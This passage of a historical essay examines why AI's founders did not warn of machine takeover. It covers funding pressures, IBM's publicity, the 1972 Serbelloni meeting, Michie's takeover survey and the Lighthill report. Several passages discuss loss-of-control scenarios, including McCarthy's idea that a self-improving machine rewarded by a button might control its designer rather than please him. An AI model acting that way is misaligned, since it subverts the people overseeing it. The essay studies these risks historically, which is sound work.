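Support for the belief that people would use the machines well was more qualified and came mostly from outside the founders' circle. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) argued that any useful tool can do harm in the wrong hands, and that a competent manager would understand the basis for a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override it. But Buchanan, who worked at Stanford, admitted that programs were hard to understand and that managers had already given up some of their responsibility to technology. He was describing what good use would require, not saying he expected it. He also thought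 Weizenbaum's alternative was too broad, because almost any interesting research has side effects that nobody can fully foresee.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was more pessimistic about the users. In a review he sent to the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) called the historical record "less reassuring" about giving more power to irrational people. But he doubted that Weizenbaum or anyone else could tell which inventions were dangerous. A machine that understood speech might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but it might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. He proposed treating every complex program as an experiment and trusting it only after experience had shown that it worked. This is sensible advice when people can survive a program's failures, but it wouldn't have helped with Wiener's machine for fighting a nuclear war, because nobody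 would have had a chance to learn from its first failure.

Among the founders, Simon came closest to trusting the users when he expressed "great respect" for people's ability to adapt, though he was referring to their ability to spend money.

### Machines as acceptable successors

A founder who was content to see machines take humanity's place could have expected a complete takeover and stayed calm. There are only hints of this attitude from the early years. Minsky told Burck in 1964 that intelligent machines might dominate the coming era, but in the words Burck printed, he didn't say whether he would welcome it. His 1966 aside about whether people would want to keep control is a slightly stronger hint, but it is only half a sentence, which is too little to establish that he held this view.

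Researchers at Michie's 1972 meeting discussed people merging with intelligent computers into "mixed societies". According to Powell, they didn't list this among the risks and called it "controversial as to whether good or bad". In 1974, Simon proposed a dinner-table vote on letting computers replace people, but he specified computers that shared human values. That condition makes the idea much less alarming, since such machines would carry on much of what people care about. A vote would also leave the decision with people.

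The well-known writings that welcomed machines as our successors came later. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, who was seven at the time of the Dartmouth meeting, looked forward to machines as humanity's descendants. In his 1994 essay "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", Minsky answered that they would, and that they would be our children. He may have felt the same way in 1966, but the essay doesn't prove that he did.

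Even a founder who sincerely held this view would have had a reason to speak up, because machines would replace everyone, and most people hadn't agreed to that.

### How far "unexamined" is fair

Darrach reported in the 1970 *Life* article that all the researchers he asked agreed that a human-level machine could "wipe out war and poverty" (Muehlhauser reprints the passage). If they did say this, it would be the least examined form of the benevolence assumption, but Darrach's reporting is too unreliable to establish that any of them did.

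Simon did examine his optimism about jobs. By 1966 he had built a model, identified the condition under which it would fail, and defended his conclusions against a serious critic. But the model was based on machines that need workers, and he didn't examine whether it would still hold for the machines he was predicting.

The replies to Weizenbaum can't show what McCarthy or Michie had thought through in 1960, because both men were reacting to an attack, and they wrote in 1976, when most researchers had stopped expecting human-level machines soon. "Unexamined" seems about right for the belief that more intelligent machines would judge better. Neisser's objection appeared in 1964 in the same *Fortune* article as the predictions of Simon, Newell and Minsky, and the only researcher who answered it there did so anonymously, with a joke.

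## Funding, publicity and the standing of a new field

A founder could have seen the danger and taken it seriously, but kept quiet because he needed sponsors, students and respect to build his field. He would have promised a great deal and left out anything that might frighten people. If so, the fourth premise, that the founders were free and willing to speak, is false.

Almost anyone who starts a new field has a motive to play down its dangers, so the motive alone doesn't explain why AI's founders raised no alarm. A founder who sincerely saw no danger would have said nothing whether or not he needed a grant. The explanation also needs evidence that a founder privately saw more danger than he admitted in public, such as a worried letter or a remark to a friend that he would not have made to a sponsor. If he privately thought human-level machines were further off than he claimed, he was overselling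 his work, but he also had less danger to hide.

### An essay in defence of the field

The best evidence of the motive is *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, an essay by Paul Armer, the head of computing at RAND, reprinted in the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. Armer openly aimed to improve the climate for research on artificial intelligence. He blamed hostility to the field partly on exaggerated claims by computer manufacturers' publicity departments. He also appealed to competition with the Soviet Union, an argument likely to impress readers at RAND, which the Air Force had set up.

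Armer mentions a machine that might approach "super-human" status but names no danger from it. Naming one would have helped his argument about the Soviet Union, since Americans would have had more reason not to let a rival be the first to build a machine that could do grave harm. That he didn't use this argument suggests that he wasn't thinking of such harm. An advocate trying to calm a hostile audience would also have had good reason to leave out the danger, but he would probably have left out the word "super-human" too.

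Armer was not one of the founders, so at most his essay shows what a friendly manager thought the field needed.

### Who paid, and what they wanted

In the early years there was little money to protect. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth summer workshop, although its officers were sceptical at first. The Air Force, through RAND, paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist. At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky began their project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with the head of a laboratory that depended on military money. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they helped supervise his graduate students.

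The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research under Licklider, the psychologist who had predicted a partnership between people and computers. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it, roughly $770,000, on artificial intelligence. That yearly sum was about a hundred times the cost of the Dartmouth summer. Newell later said that nothing like it had been "in our wildest imaginings".

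Licklider justified the spending by saying that artificial intelligence was a key to advanced systems for military command and control. A sponsor with this aim would presumably have preferred to hear that machines would help commanders than that the machines might escape their control. McCarthy had a further reason to please ARPA. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), he said he had set up a large project at Stanford partly to get a large computer, which cost about as much as thirty years of one person's work.

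There is much less evidence that the sponsors influenced what anyone said. McCarthy told Aspray that once the money came, ARPA never criticised his group or tried to influence its work. RAND had been just as relaxed. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), Newell recalled that on his first day the head of the mathematics division said he had bought all of Newell's time for the year and was giving it back to him.

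Even a sponsor who never interferes may encourage applicants to promise too much. McCarthy's first proposal for research on robots said that his group would be assembling a Heathkit, an electronics kit that the buyer wired and soldered, within a couple of years. McCarthy told Aspray that people recognise only the difficulties they can immediately see. He had assumed that he could buy suitable mechanical arms, not realising that progress on them had stopped after the Second World War. The detail about the arms makes his account of an honest mistake believable, but he gave it about a quarter of a century after the proposal.

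The dates are a bigger problem for the explanation. In November 1957, Simon and Newell spoke of machines surpassing people and did not mention danger. ARPA began to pay for such research more than four years later, so the two men can't have been protecting ARPA grants. They did have smaller grants from the Air Force and the Navy. But Newell told Norberg that he had not even seen the subject as a field before it had a name, though McCarthy might have.

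Sponsors could also have influenced the founders without making them hide any fears. *Inventing Intelligence*, a thesis on the field's origins, connects the founders' ideas to the priorities of the American military and industry during the Cold War, and traces Simon's to management science and operations research. Someone who came to computers from studying how managers run organisations may have thought of an intelligent machine as a tool of control, and so never asked whether people might lose control of it. If so, his background would explain his silence, and he would have had no fear to hide from his sponsors.

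### What IBM told its customers

IBM had a commercial reason to make its machines sound harmless. Shareholders welcomed Samuel's checkers program in 1956, but they later demanded to know why IBM was wasting money on games, according to McCorduck's history of the field, quoted in *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from NCCU, a university in Taiwan. By McCorduck's account, sales executives also began to worry that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they ran a campaign that presented the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". The old saying that a machine can do only what we tell it to do became a slogan.

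McCarthy worked at IBM in the summer of 1955 and later advised its project on proving theorems in geometry. He told Aspray that the company had a "purge" of artificial intelligence in 1959, and that one alleged reason was that machines as smart as people were bad for its image. He thought this might be connected with the slogan "data processing, not computing", which made the product sound familiar to businessmen. McCarthy was partly repeating hearsay, and he exaggerated when he said the purge wiped everything out. The National Research Council confirms that an internal report of about 1960 took a strong position against broad support for the subject, but adds that work on checkers and chess continued. In 1962 IBM was still boasting in its newsletter about the checkers program's victory over Nealey.

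IBM reassured its customers by denying that its machines were intelligent, because it believed that intelligence was what frightened people. Founders who wanted to calm the same public would have dropped or at least lowered their forecasts. Simon and Minsky kept predicting machines that would equal or surpass people, a prospect Burck had listed among the public's fears, so a wish to avoid frightening the public is an unlikely reason for their silence about the danger.

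The explanation fits Samuel better than it fits any other founder. He worked for IBM when he answered Wiener in 1960, which gave him a motive to reassure people, and his main claim was suspiciously close to the company's slogan. But he also seems to have believed what he told them. He had advertised that his program could outplay him, which contradicts the image of the computer as a quick moron, and he was still defending his position in 1981, long after he had left IBM.

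### Bellman's joke

The founders' best-known critics accused them of promising too much, not of hiding a danger. Richard Bellman attacked the 1957 predictions in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), which came from RAND, where Newell was also employed. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* reprints part of the letter. Bellman advised anyone who wished to be a prophet with honour in his own time and country to follow the "Principle of Optimism", which is never to make negative predictions.

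Bellman did not explain why the principle works, but it works because a prediction that something can't happen may be disproved within a year, while someone who predicts that it will happen can always ask for more time. He used "negative prediction" to mean a forecast that machines would fail at something, so his joke isn't about warnings. It does imply that Simon and Newell made their forecasts to win admiration, though he gave no evidence that they privately believed otherwise.

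The letter is better evidence about the founders' audience. Bellman was a distinguished mathematician at the organisation where the Logic Theorist first ran, and he objected even to loose talk of thinking machines. A warning that such machines might take over would probably have struck him as another wild claim.

### Dreyfus's charge

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field at much greater length. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its research on artificial intelligence. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, an online encyclopaedia article, Armer hired him, expecting an impartial critic. Armer delayed Dreyfus's paper but eventually decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to withhold it. His decision counts a little against the idea that people at RAND would suppress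 whatever might hurt the field.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, used computer chess as his main example of what he called "intellectual smog". In 1955 Newell wrote that his proposed methods were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. In 1958 he, Shaw and Simon described a chess program that was not yet fully debugged, and the same year announced that they had written a program that plays chess. In October 1960 the program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Dreyfus complained that they kept silent about these disappointments. Simon next wrote about chess to announce a program that found "highly creative" combinations in end games. This program dealt only with combinations in which one side keeps giving check, so it had far fewer moves to consider. Dreyfus objected that Simon mentioned this restriction without emphasising it.

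Other people then repeated the claims in stronger forms. In 1959 Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the correct textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus thought the claims about Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had encouraged Wiener to say this. Wiener was already worried about learning machines, so exaggerated reports of progress would, if anything, have made him think the danger was closer.

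The chess story is the best evidence that what the founders advertised differed from what they knew. But much of Dreyfus's evidence against Newell, Shaw and Simon comes from their own papers, which suggests they weren't determined to hide their failures, though they may have published them quietly. He quotes their judgement that three chess programs, including their own, all played at about the same "mediocre" level. He also credits Newell with a candour rare in the field for admitting in December 1962 that most of the problems in organising such programs were still unsolved.

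Even if Dreyfus was right about the chess program, he was describing exaggerated progress. If Simon secretly doubted that machines would soon think, his forecasts would have been insincere, and the first premise would be false for him. He would have had little reason to fear a takeover in his lifetime, so there would be no hidden warning to explain.

Dreyfus also gives examples of exaggeration that seems to have been sincere. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years on translation by computer, with disappointing results. He quotes Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, as saying that researchers came to believe a working system was just around the corner because they had solved many problems quickly and did not realise that these were the easy ones. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written IBM's geometry program, suggested that machines would be proving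 interesting theorems in number theory within three years. The early date suggests he was sincere, since someone who only wanted to impress people would have been wiser to choose a later one.

The mathematician Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a long reply, which The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* reproduces. He called the charges against Simon defamatory, but he also reported that people had told him it was irrelevant to refute them, since others in the field really had made false claims. Technology's Stories quotes Moravec's recollection that many researchers were "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration" and had promised ARPA far too much. ARPA began to cut its funding around 1970, and British researchers also lost funding after the Lighthill report of 1973. So some people in the field probably did say things they didn't believe,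 but in these passages neither Papert nor Moravec was talking about researchers who privately feared their machines.

### What the founders said in private

Simon's private remarks, from his 1956 letter to Russell to his 1998 email to Rapaport, are the best recorded, and they are much like his public ones.

Simon was also willing to upset people. McCorduck writes that before he proposed to her a vote on letting computers replace people, he had tried the idea at a dinner party at Yale and had nearly been thrown out. A man anxious to keep outsiders from finding the subject frightening would probably not have done this. Nothing in her account suggests that he was hiding a fear.

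In 1958 Simon, Newell and Shaw published a paper in a leading psychology journal that stressed how much their theory owed to earlier work. Gigerenzer and Goldstein thought the theory was a radical break, and wondered whether the three had played this down to avoid rejection. Simon told them that it "was not a ploy, but a genuine attempt" to get beyond the rivalry between schools of psychology. He would have said this even if it had been a ploy. But if he did adjust his words to suit the profession, he made his work sound less revolutionary than it was, which is the opposite of what critics usually accuse him of.

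Minsky's case is more telling, because he raised the question of control in public while he depended on ARPA. ARPA was paying for much of his laboratory's work when his *Scientific American* essay appeared in 1966, and it continued to do so. The essay gave the question only half a sentence, so the continued funding is weak evidence of how ARPA would have reacted to a real alarm. Still, the need for money did not stop Minsky from mentioning the subject.

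### Promoting and warning at once

The heads of today's AI companies have far more to sell than the founders did, yet some of them warn of catastrophe. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at an event held by the news site Axios that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". In November 2025 OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations*, in which it expected AI systems to make significant discoveries from 2028 onwards. It also called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) discussed AI systems that might act against their makers' wishes and people who might use AI for mass killing or to seize power. He asked for laws requiring AI developers to be open about the risks.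 Both publications are alarms because each warns of grave harm and calls for action.

A motive to promote a technology does not by itself keep people quiet about its dangers. The founders' wish for publicity explains their silence even less well if these warnings are themselves good publicity, as a cynic might argue, because a machine that could threaten humanity must be impressive. To explain the silence this way, the cynic would also have to claim that talk of danger would have hurt the founders in a way that it doesn't hurt companies now.

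There is some evidence for this. IBM's sales executives believed that fear would cost them customers. Many scientists doubted that machines could think at all. In 1969 John Pierce, who had argued with McCarthy and Minsky at MIT, published a letter about speech recognition. The National Research Council reports that he complained in it of mad scientists and untrustworthy engineers. Readers like him would have taken a warning about superhuman machines as another boast. Amodei's listeners, by contrast, could try his company's product for themselves.

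The founders also had few sources of money. McCarthy told Aspray that he had asked only ARPA to fund his work on artificial intelligence, and the agency supplied most of the country's funding for the subject. If it had lost interest, he would have had to approach sponsors he did not know. Simon and Newell were a little safer, because from about 1961 the National Institute of Mental Health also funded them. A company today can lose one investor or customer and still have others.

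These differences make it plausible that a warning would have hurt a founder. But Simon and Minsky had already annoyed the sceptics with their forecasts by the time the question of danger arose. Adding that someone should make sure such machines could be controlled would hardly have made either man look more foolish to Bellman or Pierce, and it might have made them look more responsible. And although their funding was small in the late 1950s and under threat from about 1970, ARPA was generous and left researchers alone in the mid-1960s, when Minsky published his boldest forecasts.

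A weaker form of the explanation is harder to dismiss, because people tend to believe what suits them. Samuel worked for a company that wanted customers to see its machines as obedient, so it suited him to think that machines always would be. A researcher whose laboratory was growing every year may also not have looked very hard for reasons to slow down. Comparing public and private statements can't test this idea, because a man who had convinced himself would say the same thing in both. But he would then have been free to speak and would have seen nothing to warn about. The money would help to explain why he assumed machines would be controllable or benevolent, and that assumption would explain his silence.

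## Naming the dangers and postponing action: the 1972 Serbelloni meeting

A founder could also have accepted that the danger was real but thought it too early to act. Unusually good evidence about this view comes from a meeting in June 1972, when ten men spent five days beside Lake Como discussing what machine intelligence might do to people. They wrote down the dangers they foresaw and suggested some remedies, but did not agree on any action.

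### Who came and who paid

Michie organised the meeting and began asking the Rockefeller Foundation for support in August 1970. The foundation, which had paid for the Dartmouth summer, provided money and a venue, the Villa Serbelloni. Powell reconstructed the meeting from Michie's papers and the foundation's files.

McCarthy was the only one of the five founders who came. The other participants included Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Alan Robinson of Syracuse, Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker whom Michie wanted as a "lay assessor". The villa's director, William Olson, thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". It did have a psychologist, Michie's wife Jean Hayes Michie. Michie insisted that she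 was a "bona fide member", but Olson counted her among the wives. Green left her out of his written outline of the discussion, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

In April 1971 Michie planned to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". He told the foundation that it would deal with possible threats to man, such as unemployment, damage to people's intellectual self-image and military dangers. By June 1972 the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and the agenda covered good applications as well as bad ones. Under the new title, participants could discuss implications without asking who ought to do what.

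Many of the ideas came from Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh but didn't attend. Michie had sent the foundation a 1971 paper in which Gregory argued that important effects often have origins that nobody notices. His example was horse-drawn buses, which led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. Gregory also argued that measuring the results of a machine judge could not settle whether a machine should be a judge, because that was a moral question. Michie also circulated I. J. Good's paper on machines far more intelligent than people, which gave the group the case for worrying about such machines.

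### The dangers and the remedies

Green's outline lists "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", and loss of freedom as people hand decisions to machines. It also lists city control networks that ignore human values, "aids for political megalomaniacs", new methods of surveillance and persuasion that would allow a democratic tyranny, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". Four years later, Weizenbaum accused researchers in his book of not asking such questions.

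In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article for *Nature*, Michie (1973) explained how the loss of control might happen. Engineers would first computerise telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banking and hospitals by ordinary methods, then connect the separate networks. Later they would add planning and decision-making abilities borrowed from robots developed for space and the deep sea. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This could happen without any machine rebelling or being as intelligent as a person. The scenario is close to Wiener's fear that people would fail to keep up with their machines, although Michie had not included Wiener's 1960 article in the reading.

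As countermeasures, Michie suggested procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. Someone would still have to understand the programs that understand other programs, but this problem isn't insurmountable, because checking work can be much simpler than producing it. For instance, a program can check each step of a proof without the ingenuity required to find the proof. But somebody would have to say exactly what human values are before anyone could check that a city's control network respects them.

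The proposals for dealing with megalomaniacs were weaker. Green's outline suggests that the state monitor access to large databases, and Bobrow favoured having the government control large collections of data. Either measure might stop a private conspirator but would not help if the megalomaniac ran the government. State monitoring could also contribute to the tyranny on the list.

The group signed a joint conclusion for the foundation. It acknowledged "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences" from computing and automation, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. It didn't propose any action or say what degree would be significant, so the signatories had no way to tell when to stop waiting.

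Michie's article publicly named a grave danger and proposed remedies, which is much more than Simon or Minsky had done. It still fell short of an alarm, because Michie wrote only that a danger "could then arise" and that counter-measures "might include" the ones he described. He expected the study of these questions to take several years and thought technical progress in the meantime would give it a firmer basis.

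### What 67 computer scientists expected

At the villa, Michie handed out the same questionnaire on the first and last days, presumably to see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. He asked how many years, on a scale from five to fifty, would pass before machines had "intelligence approximating that of adult humans". He also asked whether such machines would enhance people's intellectual and cultural life, cause it to atrophy or leave it unaffected, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate takeover.

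The same questionnaire went to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and Michie published their answers in *Nature*. He gave the timelines only as a graph. About 27 per cent of those who answered expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that (the total is 101 because of rounding).

These figures are rougher than they look. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 answers and noted that there seem to have been only five options, so someone who expected to wait thirty-five years may have chosen fifty because nothing closer was available. AI Impacts' summary of the poll, *Michie Survey*, also notes that Michie said very little about his method, so it isn't clear how well the 67 represented their field.

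Even so, the poll shows that the founders' short forecasts were a minority view by 1972. Simon's 1960 forecast had only eight years left. Minsky's forecasts extended into the 1990s, which puts him with or near the quarter who expected human-level machines by 1992. He was more optimistic than most of his colleagues but not eccentric. The median answer was fifty years, which Grace notes is longer than the median in almost all later surveys up to 2015.

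The poll is weaker evidence about the 1950s and early 1960s. By 1972 researchers had seen fifteen years of programs that did less than their creators had hoped, and some may have lengthened their forecasts. Grace thinks the field may have been extremely optimistic at the very beginning. She also warns that public statements tend to be more optimistic than the field as a whole, and that a collection she consulted had only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Judging the early field by its famous quotations therefore means relying on a few men who were inclined to make predictions.

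When asked directly about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half of those who replied called it "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". These answers suggest that the danger had occurred to some people in the field, yet hardly any specialists were saying in print that the risk was serious.

Respondents who called the risk substantial may have thought it was far off. The question was about an "ultimate" takeover and gave no date, so someone who expected human-level machines in the 22nd century could have given that answer and felt no urgency. The puzzle applies to people who expected both early machines and a serious risk. Michie didn't report how many gave both answers. If the two answers were unrelated, about half of the 27 per cent would have given both, or eight or nine of the 63 respondents. The true number could be anywhere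 from none to about seventeen. Michie didn't name the respondents, so nobody can say whether any of the founders was among them.

### McCarthy's reasons for waiting

People often quote McCarthy as saying that it was "too early to speculate", but the source of the phrase is doubtful. Powell takes it from a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, which says that McCarthy refused to join the meeting for this reason. Powell's own research shows that McCarthy attended as an expert speaker. If the book is wrong about his attendance, the quotation may be wrong too.

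In April 1972, McCarthy worked out what he would say at the meeting, and his plan makes his reasons clearer. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but that some fundamental discoveries were still missing. He already gave the range of five to 500 years that Muehlhauser could trace back only to 1977. So McCarthy had given up any short, definite timetable at least five years earlier than the published record suggests, though this doesn't show what he expected in the early 1960s.

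McCarthy also expected machines to surpass human intelligence. He thought robots were unlikely to become people's equal partners, because a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent as soon as somebody built the next generation of computers. So by 1972 the second premise was true of McCarthy, Simon, Newell and Minsky, four of the five founders.

He was not alarmed, because he thought a machine would not want freedom or power unless somebody took the trouble to give it human motives. He also thought it would be easier and better to build one that told people how to reach their goals within constraints they set. Safeguards could ensure that people understood the consequences before they acted on its advice. Like Samuel, he assumed that people could control machines, but his version was more careful because the machine would only advise and people would decide. But the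 people setting the constraints would still have to think of everything they wanted to protect, which was the difficulty in Wiener's story of the monkey's paw.

McCarthy did see a danger in machines that improved themselves in ways their makers didn't understand. If a designer rewarded such a machine by pressing a button, the machine might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. This warning is much more specific than Minsky's half-sentence of 1966, because it explains why a machine with no desire for power might still try to control people. McCarthy considered the existing work on such machines too primitive to be dangerous.

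He concluded that decisions about how to use human-level machines could wait until researchers understood intelligence well enough to produce it. With AI, as Powell quotes him, people would "understand the consequences of alternate policies much better" than they did in 1972. They could also ask the machine. He had told Michie beforehand that he doubted the meeting would be useful and that they might just waste each other's time.

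### Asking the machine

The plan to ask the machine which policy to adopt looks circular. People need a policy because they don't know whether the machine is safe, and until they know, they can't trust its answer. For example, a machine that had learned to control the person at the button would presumably recommend keeping him there.

McCarthy's plan to ask the machine for advice could avoid circularity, depending on how people built the machine. He wanted researchers to work out what intelligence is and then write programs based on that knowledge. If they succeeded, their own understanding would give them grounds to trust the machine, without relying on anything it told them. The plan is therefore reasonable for the machine he hoped to build but useless for the self-improving one he thought might be dangerous.

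McCarthy thought his own approach was more likely to succeed, but he couldn't make anyone else follow it. If the other approach succeeded first, nobody would have a trustworthy machine to consult. By his own reasoning, then, the choice between the two approaches was the one policy question that couldn't wait for a machine's advice. Today's language models, which are trained by reward, are closer to the kind of machine he distrusted.

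People could also consult a machine without trusting it if they could check its answers. Checking works well for a proof but badly for a forecast of a policy's effects, since people may have to adopt the policy to find out whether the forecast was right.

Eight years later, McCarthy's *Social Consequences of Computer Technology* (1980) recommended a similar attitude to new technology in general: "Let it be tried. If it works badly we can always do something else." McCarthy was writing mainly about home computers and public databases. This is good advice for those technologies, but not for machines that might take over, because people could not undo a takeover.

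### Could anyone have started in 1972?

The best argument for waiting, which doesn't depend on the machine's advice, is that nobody in 1972 knew how a human-level machine would work, so detailed safeguards designed then would probably not have fit it. McCarthy thought researchers had probably not even identified the fundamental problems. In 1974 he compared deciding how to use such machines to writing a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch rabbits.

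Later events support him on this. Powell notes that researchers largely abandoned the approach the Serbelloni group had in mind, in which people write out a program's knowledge and rules as symbols. Powell also notes that many of the harms the group listed came through neural networks, which it had not considered. A 1972 manual on auditing symbolic programs would be little help in understanding a network with billions of adjustable numbers.

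But many of the dangers the group listed didn't depend on how the machines were designed. Countries can race each other to build any powerful machine, and a tyrant can use one however it works inside. The gap between what people ask for and what they want existed in Samuel's checkers program and still exists in neural networks. Even without knowing how to build such machines, researchers in 1972 could have studied how to state goals, who should be allowed to use the machines, and how rival countries might agree on limits.

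The case for waiting also assumes that there will be enough time later. Suppose that safeguards take ten years to develop, and that researchers learn how to build the machine five years before they have it running. If they start on the safeguards only when they know the design, they will finish five years too late, whether the machine arrives in 1990 or 2090. McCarthy had particular reason to fear a short interval between understanding the design and finishing the machine. He thought that a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's might be needed, which could come without much notice, and that a human-level machine would overtake people within one generation of computers.

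The case for waiting is a good argument against detailed engineering but a poor one against study. After the meeting, Michie asked for only £4,000 to fund a two-year study, and the people who had attended gave him very little support.

### The Lighthill report

Powell calls the group's claim that it was too early "disingenuous". She thinks it came partly from the participants' own confident speculations about the future and partly from threats to their funding. The main threat was an inquiry into British research on artificial intelligence.

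Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to carry out an inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI). The council was the main source of money for British university science, and it wanted help deciding which AI research requests to fund. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes Lighthill as a famous hydrodynamicist with no previous acquaintance with the field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council gave this apparently independent inquiry a preliminary steer, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

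Lighthill divided the field into three categories: advanced automation (A), computer studies of the nervous system (C), and a "bridge" between them (B), which mostly meant building robots. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he recognised tangible gains from factory automation and benefits to psychology and neurology, but was far more dismissive of research into artificial intelligence for its own sake. Michie's robots at Edinburgh fell into category B. Agar noticed that Michie had drawn almost the same map, with a question mark on the connecting piece, in his own report on the state of the field in 1964, and concluded that Lighthill must have taken the scheme from Michie, directly or indirectly.

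The council published the survey with comments from four other scientists, including Michie (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). McCarthy and Michie also argued with Lighthill in a televised debate. McCarthy later recalled pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, who worked on turbulence himself, stunned McCarthy by replying that it was time to give up on it.

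### Was the plea sincere?

Some of the evidence supports Powell. Michie knew about the inquiry well before the meeting. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Lighthill listed Michie among the people he had consulted, along with Green, McCarthy and Robinson, who were also at the villa. Over the same period, the agenda grew to include benefits and industrial uses, as one would expect from an organiser whose critics were asking what his research was good for.

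The dates allow other explanations. Michie was still using the word "responsibility" in April 1971, and the earliest letter from Flowers to Lighthill that Agar cites is from September of that year. If Michie changed the title between those dates, the inquiry had nothing to do with it. He may have borrowed the new wording from Gregory's paper, "Social implications of intelligent machines". Michie's first written response to the report dates from August 1972, two months after the meeting, so in June he may have known that a threat existed without knowing how bad it was.

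The threat to British funding also can't explain why people who didn't depend on that funding wanted to wait. McCarthy's money came from American sponsors, and Powell herself attributes his view more to optimism about the technology. McCarthy privately gave Michie the same reasons he planned to give the group. Balfour had no laboratory to protect, and he too was unsure that "the time is yet right to embark on any such exercise".

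The strongest evidence that Michie wasn't hiding the dangers to protect his grants is that he published one of them, the loss of control of city networks, in *Nature* on 23 February 1973, at the height of the quarrel over the report. His reply to his critics, "Machine intelligence in the bicycle shed", had appeared in *New Scientist* the day before. The *Nature* article is mostly a defence of the field, and its first reference is to Lighthill's survey. If Michie had thought that talk of danger would cost him his funding, he would have had good reason to leave out the last page, where he described it.

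Lighthill's criticism gave Michie little reason to offer reassurance about a takeover anyway, because Lighthill doubted that general-purpose robots would ever amount to much. Someone with that doubt wants to see results. The inquiry probably did push Michie towards talking about benefits, but there is much less evidence that it pushed him, or anyone else at the villa, into pretending that it was too early to act.

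Powell also argues that the group was happy to speculate while saying that it was too early to do so. That would be a contradiction, but the group's joint conclusion said only that the technology needed more time, and one can list the risks of a machine and still think it too early to regulate it. McCarthy, however, was inconsistent. He thought that people knew too little to make policy, yet he was confident that adequate safeguards were possible and that the machines would give good advice. Knowing so little was also a reason not to dismiss the dangers. His inconsistency seems to reflect the benevolence assumption more than dishonesty.

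### Michie's attempts to continue

Michie wanted to keep the same group for the two-year study and to call more witnesses on education and politics, two subjects he admitted the meeting had treated superficially. Balfour advised against it because there "seemed rather little support" among the others. Michie wanted a modest sum for the study, about eight times the £491.40 that, according to Agar, Lighthill charged the council for 39 days' work on his survey.

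He tried to hold a second meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money and participants. He had begun to look outside the field for what he called "broadening influences", and invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad. His letters to Balfour show his frustration that the researchers from the villa had lost interest.

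Michie may have agreed with McCarthy that it was too early to decide on policies, but he didn't think it was too early to study them. The others could have argued, consistently, that the study could wait in 1976 as easily as in 1972 because the technology was still decades away, but the same argument would have justified turning him down every year until the machines arrived.

He also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh on the social effects of machine intelligence. The only preliminary reading he recommended was *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which asked experts when various intelligent products would appear and whether people ought to want them. The researchers did the study even though they said machines were "still remote" from anything like human thought.

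## People who shared the forecast and did see a danger

Like Simon and Minsky, I. J. Good expected intelligent machines within a generation, yet he wrote about the danger of extermination. The short forecast therefore can't by itself explain why Simon and Minsky raised no alarm, and any other difference between them and Good might be the cause.

### Turing's schoolmaster

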